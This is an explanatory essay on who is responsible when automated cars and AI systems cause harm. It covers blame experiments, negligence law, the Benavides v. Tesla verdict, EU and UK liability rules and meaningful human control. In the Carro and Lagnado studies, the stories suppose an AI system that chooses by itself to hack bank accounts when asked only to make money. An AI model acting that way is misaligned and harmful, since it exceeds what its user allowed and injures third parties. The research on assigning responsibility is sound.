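In one version, Robyn is watching the road. In the other four, she is distracted for a short or a long time, either because she chose to look for a podcast or read the news, or because her mind wandered. (The printed summary of the long daydream still contains the phrase "a few seconds", which may have weakened the comparison between short and long.) Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was, whether she could take control successfully, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident.

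Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less aware of the situation and less able to take over, but they still held her mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. How able she seemed to take over had no significant effect on her own rating. The 99% confidence interval for that effect ran from −0.07 to 0.23 points of responsibility per point of ability. Even at the top of that range, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would be rated only about 12 points less responsible. Whether she had chosen to read or had drifted into a daydream also had no significant effect.

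The researchers call this a culpability gap. They assume that a driver's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the car, and argue that participants blamed Robyn more than was reasonable. The argument is strong for the daydreaming driver, since minds tend to wander during monotonous supervision, which even highly trained pilots struggle with. It is weaker for the driver who opened a news article, because she made herself less able to respond.

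Many participants made a similar point about all the drivers, writing that Robyn had committed herself to supervising the car or that the manual had told her what to expect. The word "responsible" was deliberately broad, so some of them may have been rating her duties more than her blame. Also, 201 of the 250 people recruited rarely or never drove such cars.

### Who caused the theft?

Other studies of how people blame humans and machines have given mixed results. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tried to find out why. In five online studies of people in the UK and the US, they varied who made which decision in a story about a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how far it could have foreseen the loss. They also rated how likely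 the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. The next two studies changed how much the AI decided and then swapped the roles:

| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
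|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, and AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, and AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, and human does it | 56 for AI's order, 84 for the human's act | | | |

In the last of these stories, blame averaged 87 for the human and 57 for the AI. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose hacking, the human scored 93 for cause and 94 for blame, and the AI scored 27 and 26.

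Participants attributed most of the causation to the party who chose the crime, whether human or AI, when the other party had asked only for money. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, they attributed more causation to the human, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse than a person.

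Chockler and Halpern's measure would not reproduce this pattern, because it gives each party a degree of responsibility of 1 if the theft needed both the request and the hacking. When the human ordered the hacking, participants also thought the loss would have been about equally likely without the human (24%) as without the AI (22%), yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. They evidently based their ratings on more than what would have happened without each party.

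In the fourth study, the story also included the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer highly causal, although it was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user compared with the earlier stories, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave him an average rating of 25 as a cause, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, although he did the same thing in both versions. The ratings come from separately recruited groups, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the participants, but it is large enough to suggest that the description mattered.

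### Where the machine's share of fault goes

Courts can't make an AI system pay damages, so any fault people assign to it has to be moved to another party or dropped. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide fault for accidental harms involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four stories, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

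About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so more often in the two stories where the company helped cause the harm (40% and 37% of answers) than in the two where it didn't (16% and about 10%). Some participants may have blamed the AI as a way of blaming the company, though the stories also differed in other ways. Blaming the AI was at most weakly associated with believing that the AI systems participants used could plan or feel.

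Three participants gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| The other's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

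The participant who assigned the company 55% gave it all the fault removed from the AI. The one who chose 47% kept the three remaining shares in roughly their original proportions. The one who chose 30% reduced the company's share and moved fault to the victim and the user.

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame towards the victim or the user "blame leakage". If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the remaining parties' shares should instead grow in proportion, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). The amount of leakage therefore depends on a norm about where the fault should have gone, just as a FeAR score depends on its baseline.

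Everyone answered first with the AI and then without it. No group answered the same question twice, so some of the shifts may be second thoughts or ordinary inconsistency. The 27% is the more cautious estimate because it excludes people who only scaled up their earlier shares.

The study also suggests that people's fault percentages are better for ranking parties than for measuring how much fault each one has. Using questions from a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants said whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, those with more of these obligations and abilities received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 percentage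 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% for shuffled shares.

So people's judgments give a designer much better evidence for a ranking of responsibility than for exact shares. The ranking also depends on obligation and ability, which purely causal measures leave out.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system she barely controlled. Her taking the blame protects the system and those who built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

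The valve operator could have closed the valve, so her failure to do so was a cause of the explosion, and her degree of responsibility is 1. The monitor's degree is also 1. So is the manager's, in a larger model, if giving the operator her own gauge would have prevented the explosion. An investigator who calculates the degree only for the operator may therefore conclude that the explosion was her fault alone, when the failure was shared.

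The experiments partly support Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Robyn's case fits well, because participants blamed her far more than the car or its manufacturer even though they recognised that she was less able to take over. The case of the user who asked an AI to make money doesn't fit, because participants put most of the blame on the AI. This may be because Robyn had a duty to watch the car, whereas the user had broken no rule. The mock jurors also shifted fault to victims, who are not operators, so blame leakage is broader than a moral crumple zone.

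To show that an operator is in a moral crumple zone, we first need some view of how much blame would be fair, because an operator who is blamed heavily may deserve it.

### Should a measure match people's judgments or correct them?

A carmaker that wants to predict how the public will react to a crash needs a measure that matches people's judgments, including their mistakes. Someone deciding who was actually responsible also has reasons to match people's judgments. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and people may reasonably reject a result that makes no sense to them. Halpern's appeal to normality, described earlier, brings his definition of causation closer to ordinary speech.

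But a measure that matched people's judgments would also reproduce their errors. If describing an AI as two components halves the contribution people attribute to the user, a company could reduce its customers' measured responsibility by rewriting a product description. Few people would defend that difference if they saw the two descriptions side by side.

A formal measure can also overcorrect for harsh judgments by assigning too little blame. Suppose Robyn's car asks for an emergency takeover on one trip in 10,000. Opening the news article then raises the chance of a crash on her trip by at most 0.0001, so her blame for choosing to read is at most 0.0001 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Even someone who thinks participants were too harsh on her would probably want a higher value for a driver who stops watching the road.

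One way to test whether people's judgments need correcting is to give them the relevant facts and see whether they change their minds. The participants who judged Robyn were not told how badly people supervise automation, and the researchers say it is an open question whether this information would change their ratings. If informed participants blamed the daydreaming driver much less, a measure that gave her a low value would correct a factual mistake. If they still blamed her because she had agreed to watch the road, the dispute would be about what drivers owe to others, which a formula could not settle.

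## How does the law divide responsibility between people, companies and AI systems?

Courts must decide what a driver owes to others, because someone has to bear the cost of a crash. The injured person usually sues for negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, that the harm falls within the scope of the defendant's liability, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Courts consider causation twice, first to decide whether the breach in fact caused the harm and then to limit how far liability extends.

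For the question of fact, courts normally apply the but-for test to the defendant's breach, not to everything the defendant did. For example, the engineer who skipped the test of emergency stops with traffic close behind isn't liable merely because she helped to build the car and there would have been no collision without it. The court asks what would have happened if she had run the test. If the test would have found nothing wrong, her carelessness made no difference and the claim fails. The law therefore uses a baseline action, as FeAR does, and in law the baseline is what a careful person would have done.

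The claimant only has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. She normally recovers full damages if the court thinks there is a 60% chance that the test would have prevented the collision, and nothing if it thinks the chance is 40%.

The second question, often called legal or proximate causation, is whether the harm is closely enough related to what made the act careless. Suppose the untested braking leads to a recall, and a fire at the garage destroys a car waiting for repair. The car would not have been there if the engineer had done her job. But garage fires are not among the risks that make it careless to skip a braking test, so she isn't liable for the loss. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that general type, even if she couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

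### Can an AI system's unexpected act break the chain?

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), asked when a later event stops an earlier act from counting as the cause. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it. A free, deliberate and informed act by another person breaks the causal chain. So does a coincidence, such as a tree happening to fall on someone just after an attacker knocks him down.

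For Hart and Honoré, a later event breaks the causal chain if it is another person's free and informed choice or a coincidence. An AI system's unexpected act doesn't fit either category well, because the law treats the system as an object and the developer's own training produced the behaviour, even if nobody predicted it. On these principles, the act is closer to a breeze that spreads a fire someone has lit, which doesn't break the chain, so a developer can't escape liability just by showing that the system surprised everyone.

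She may still argue that she was careful, or that nobody could have foreseen that type of harm. Whether the second argument succeeds depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. A company that tests hacking agents can foresee that they might attack outsiders' computers, though not which flaw they will exploit.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not make them automatically liable.

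What a person does between the developer's act and the harm is more likely to break the chain of causation. If a user deliberately orders an agent to empty bank accounts, the developer can plausibly say that the theft was the user's doing. That argument fails if the developer had a duty to prevent that misuse. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a burglary because he had left the house unlocked. Careless users are a different case because they don't intend the harm, as when a driver looks away from the road and hits someone.

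### What each kind of claim requires

The main kinds of liability require proof of different causal links:

| Basis of liability | Causal link the claimant must prove | What else she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | From the defendant's carelessness to the harm | That the defendant owed her a duty and breached it |
| Strict product liability | From a defect in the product to the harm | That the product was defective |
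| Vicarious liability | From an employee's wrong to the harm | That the wrong was closely connected with the job |

Negligence is the hardest claim to prove against the makers of a learning system. The claimant must identify a careless act by someone who collected the data, trained the model or adapted it, and then show that she would not have been harmed if that person had taken care. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she must still show that the defect caused her harm.

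A bank may be vicariously liable for a prejudiced loan officer's decision even if the bank did not contribute to it. A scoring system can't commit a wrong in law, so an applicant it rejects would need another basis for a claim, such as the bank's own carelessness in choosing or checking the system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and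 seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs.

The evidence against Tesla appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The owner's manual told drivers to use automated steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on country roads like the one where the crash happened. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then resumed using Autopilot. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian,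 but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

The plaintiffs' experts argued that the design led to the crash both through McGee's behaviour and through the car's failure to act. They said that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and that Tesla should have confined it to suitable roads and monitored drivers better. One expert, Alan Moore, also said that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or at least to slow down considerably.

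Both explanations had weaknesses. The experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers had crashed at the same junction in cars that didn't have it. Tesla said it had designed the automatic braking system to prevent collisions with vehicles ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked car. The parties also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched the system off.

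Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing the injuries, though not necessarily the only or main one. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had led McGee to rely on it too much, and rejected Tesla's argument that he was indisputably the sole cause. The plaintiffs had argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. Hart and Honoré's principle supports the same conclusion, since McGee was careless but did not choose to hit anyone.

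In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The full compensatory award comes from Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, and the reduced amounts from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026):

| | For Benavides Leon's death | For Angulo's injuries | Total |
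|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation before the division | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | | $242.6 million |

Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's 67%, because Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. McGee was not on trial because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In places where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, the plaintiffs could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to seek McGee's share from him.

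Jurors don't explain their percentages, so we can only identify evidence consistent with them. McGee's larger share fits his admissions, his speed and his record of ignoring warnings. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) attributes Tesla's share to a finding that Autopilot had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending.

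The percentages are hard to read as shares of causation. If the plaintiffs were right, the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and the defective design. Chockler and Halpern's measure would then give each a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would give each 1/2. The jury presumably chose 67 and 33 instead of equal shares because it also considered something other than causation, most likely how badly each had behaved. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on Autopilot.

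The division also affects the punitive damages. Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, argued that Florida caps them at three times the compensation awarded against the company, or about $128 million. A cap of three times the full $129 million in compensation would be far higher than the punitive damages the jury awarded. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of responsibility shifted from Tesla to McGee lowers the cap by nearly $4 million.

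Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported Tesla in a *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the missing features were not industry custom in 2019, that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for phantom threats, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. The point about phantom threats is serious, but it applies only to automatic braking. The plaintiffs also had evidence that Cadillac already confined its system to suitable roads in 2019, and the American transport safety board had recommended such limits to Tesla in 2017.

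The plaintiffs filed their answer in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The 67/33 division therefore stands for now, but the court could overturn it.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

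A European victim of a similar crash will soon have an easier claim. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace one from 1985. The new directive keeps strict liability but changes what counts as a product and how claimants can prove their case.

Software now counts as a product even when a company supplies it as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) lists the exceptions, including free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

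A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A seller's liability for a learning system may therefore depend on how the system behaves after the sale as well as on the day of the sale.

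The rules on evidence may matter most. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her case plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. An understandable form would help an injured person who received only raw logs.

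The court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

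The *Benavides* plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla replies that the court found no bad faith in its handling of the data. Under the new European rules, if a manufacturer in that position failed to comply with a disclosure order, a court could presume that its product was defective.

The directive also treats shared causation differently from Florida law. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a driver's carelessness, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own carelessness can. Under the directive, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders full compensation on the facts the Florida jury found, and the 67/33 division would matter only in a later dispute between the manufacturer and the driver.

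But the new rules leave large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A creditworthy applicant rejected by a bank's scoring system has suffered none of these. A company also could not use the directive if another firm's agents attacked its computers.

The original text applied the directive to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports a correction to "after December 8", which adds products first sold on the 9th. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so both sets of rules will be in use for years.

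EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive is supposed to produce uniform rules, but Jones Day found that some of the drafts already differed in potentially significant ways. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though the Irish government said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters to victims because a person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that her country has not put into national law.

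### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. This might have helped the rejected loan applicant, who would find it hard to link a careless choice at the bank or its supplier to her score.

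The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 amid concern about over-regulation, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault claims. Micallef Grimaud describes a shift away from liability and towards rules that companies must follow in advance, chiefly those in the EU's AI Act. Such rules may prevent harm, but they don't determine who should pay when it occurs anyway.

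### Britain's authorised self-driving companies

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before the government will authorise the vehicle. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. The company is called the authorised self-driving entity, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle drives badly.

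The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, he can't normally be prosecuted for the way it drives, but he remains responsible for matters such as insurance. He loses this immunity if the car signals him to take over and he doesn't do so within a set period. If that period is too short for people to realistically regain control, the law will put them in a moral crumple zone at the handover.

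An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an automated car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim gets paid without waiting for a precise division of responsibility, which is left for the companies to settle because they can better afford a dispute.

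The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong but do not establish blame or liability. Aviation investigators work in much the same way.

The Act would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot in 2019 required a driver to watch the road, so he would still have been the driver in law. But the Act prohibits marketing that would confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints about Tesla. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

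### Who answers for a software agent?

No comparable scheme exists for agents that book travel, write code or move money. Courts have so far applied ordinary law to simpler systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. The sum was small and the decision binds no other court, but the reasoning fits the view that an AI system's act doesn't break the chain of causation.

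On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on a proposal to treat software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500 reports that the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and that a final report is due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

Treating an AI agent as a product would help people injured by a defect in it, but it would help less when the agent works as designed and the user's instructions lead to the harm. Strict liability also requires a safety standard to judge the agent against, and courts have little basis for setting one for a general-purpose agent that does something different for every user.

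### Could a formal measure serve as evidence?

Courts already use one simple formula for causation, mainly in cases about drugs and toxic substances. If r is the rate of harm among people exposed to a product divided by the rate among similar people who were not, the share of the exposed group's cases that the product caused is:

(r − 1) / r

The share exceeds 50% when r is greater than 2, so some courts ask whether the product more than doubled the risk. Shafer's farmer raised his neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%, so r is 1.5 and the share is 1/3, the same as his degree of blame. But a court would not make him pay anything under the usual standard of proof.

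The same formula could have tested the claim that Autopilot made drivers complacent. In an invented example, drivers take their eyes off the road for several seconds on 3 trips in 1,000 with the system and on 1 trip in 1,000 without it. Then r is 3, and the system caused two-thirds of the lapses that occurred with it, provided it never prevented any. That would support the plaintiffs. If the rate with the system were only 1.5 trips in 1,000, the share would fall to one-third, which would support Tesla. Either share would be an average over many drivers, and the parties would argue about how closely McGee, with his 23 strikeouts, resembled the rest.

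A structural causal model could make such an argument more orderly but couldn't settle it. In a model of the *Benavides* crash, one equation would represent whether McGee looks down if Autopilot is unavailable. The plaintiffs would write it so that he probably doesn't, and Tesla so that he does. Every measure based on the model would depend on that equation, and the experts admitted they couldn't know for certain what he would have done.

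American federal judges would also have to decide whether to admit the measure as evidence. Under the rules that followed *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether the field accepts it. For measures like FeAR and ResQu, peer review is the easiest requirement to meet. An error rate is much harder to establish, because it requires cases in which we already know the right answer. Engineers could create such cases by simulating crashes, changing one party's behaviour at a time and checking whether the measure identifies the changes that affected the outcome.

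The measure would also have to be relevant to the question before the court, so its baseline should be what the defendant had a legal duty to do. A FeAR score that compares a car with a stationary one would be irrelevant to most traffic claims. Because an opponent can always propose another model, an expert should show how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives. If it ranges from 20% to 70%, the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

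A formal measure of causal responsibility could help English judges divide a loss between wrongdoers. Judges consider both how blameworthy each wrongdoer was and the "causative potency" of what each did. The measure could inform the second consideration while leaving the first to the judge. It would be harder to use with juries. In *R v. Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal strongly discouraged experts from asking jurors in a criminal trial to weigh evidence with Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability that can be written in one line. Jurors would find the Shapley value no easier, and an expert who used it would have to explain what was being compared in terms that jurors could check against the evidence.

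## When is human control over an automated system meaningful?

Courts divide responsibility after a harm has occurred, but advocates of meaningful human control want to design systems so that somebody can prevent the harm, or answer for it if it happens.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics objected that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, that a machine should never decide who dies, and that nobody might be answerable for a war crime committed with one. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 responded to these worries by demanding meaningful human control, by which it meant that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

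Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control but disagreed about what it required. Some thought it was enough for officers to plan an attack properly and choose a suitable weapon. Others thought a person had to decide on each attack shortly before it took place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

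Like Douer and Meyer, they argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Even a substantial causal contribution from her isn't enough, because she may not understand what the machine can do or may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances.

Their theory adapts an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that she ought to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because her decision process doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so a machine can also fail to respond to its users' reasons.

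### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Good behaviour on one occasion doesn't prove that a system meets this condition, which also depends on what the system would have done if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

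Our automated car may have a similar defect. It braked for the child, as almost everyone would have wanted, but it might have braked just as hard for a plastic bag, or for a child far enough away that it could have stopped gently, even with a lorry close behind. If so, it was responding to the presence of an object rather than to people's reasons for stopping or for stopping gently. Engineers could test for this by simulating the stop many times while varying the obstacle, its distance and the traffic behind.

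The relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or other people involved, as well as those of the person in the car. A car that refuses its passenger's order to speed may therefore still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system under such control can still pursue bad goals, although the control makes it possible to hold people responsible for them.

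The tracing condition, which concerns the people involved, extends the idea that we can blame someone for a harm because of an earlier act, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink. With an automated system, the earlier act may be someone else's. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) defines the condition as requiring that the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

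Suppose an engineer knows that our car doesn't account for traffic behind it, but believes that safety is her manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the defect. The car fails the tracing condition because neither of them both knows about the defect and accepts responsibility for safety. The company could fix this by telling the manager about the defect, since he could then answer for the car's behaviour.

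A company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. In 2018 an automated Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that arbitrarily designating the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy this condition. The driver would also need suitable training and a car designed so that she could act on her responsibility.

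### Turning the conditions into engineering requirements

An engineer can't build a car from the instruction to respond to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties that designers can work towards:

| Property | What it requires | Example from the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Designers specify where the system can work and where it morally ought to work, and keep it within those limits | The maker decides how hard the car may brake when someone is close behind |
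| Compatible representations | People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | The car's software assumes realistic reaction times for the driver behind |
| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | A supervising driver who gets a second's warning is not responsible for preventing the collision |
| Links between the AI's actions and human decisions | People know they are responsible when they make morally important decisions, and others can trace the system's actions back to those decisions | A record shows who set the braking limit, and she knew that she would have to answer for it |

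The first property extends a term from the car industry, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to function. The limits have to be stated, and the system has to stay within them. The manual for George McGee's Tesla stated limits, but the car let him use automated steering on a road outside them.

The third property addresses the moral crumple zone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car whose driver must supervise it constantly, although the car doesn't check whether she is alert and its maker advertises how much it can do by itself. She has the authority to brake or steer at any moment. But if she has lost track of the traffic, or has forgotten how to handle an emergency because the car usually drives, her authority exceeds her ability. The same is true of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs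 the list an AI system produces.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their fourth property is stricter than the 2018 account. An engineer could have the right understanding without leaving any record of it, but the property requires a record so that others can check whether the tracing condition is met.

The researchers developed these properties in discussions among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with imagined cases of driving and hiring. They didn't test whether systems with these properties cause less harm or make responsibility easier to assign. They expect moral limits to be the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and much of what matters can't be quantified.

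Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare and derived nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others are:

- Distinguish people close to the system's operation, such as drivers, from those with a more distant influence, such as regulators.
- Consider the whole system, including the institutions around the machine.
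- Use the idea of meaningful control both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones.
- Keep improving control, through deliberate changes by designers and regulators and through learning by operators and machines.
- Involve a broad range of the people affected.
- Make the division of work between person and machine explicit.
- Build in backups, so that one failure doesn't lead to a catastrophe.

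Most of this is sensible but too general to settle a design dispute. The distinction between close and distant influence is the most useful, because some earlier frameworks for weapons considered only the operator. The principle about learning complicates tracing. If a car changes its behaviour as it learns on the road, an engineer who understood it when it was sold may no longer understand it a year later.

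### What if the reasons don't settle the choice?

Kozlovski objects that a system can't simply do what the relevant reasons favour, because they often don't favour any one option. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

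He argues that existing proposals for tracking don't solve this problem. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes that systems respond only to good reasons, not to whatever motivates the user. But there are good reasons for both careers. A moral operational design domain can exclude some reasons in advance, but those that remain may still conflict.

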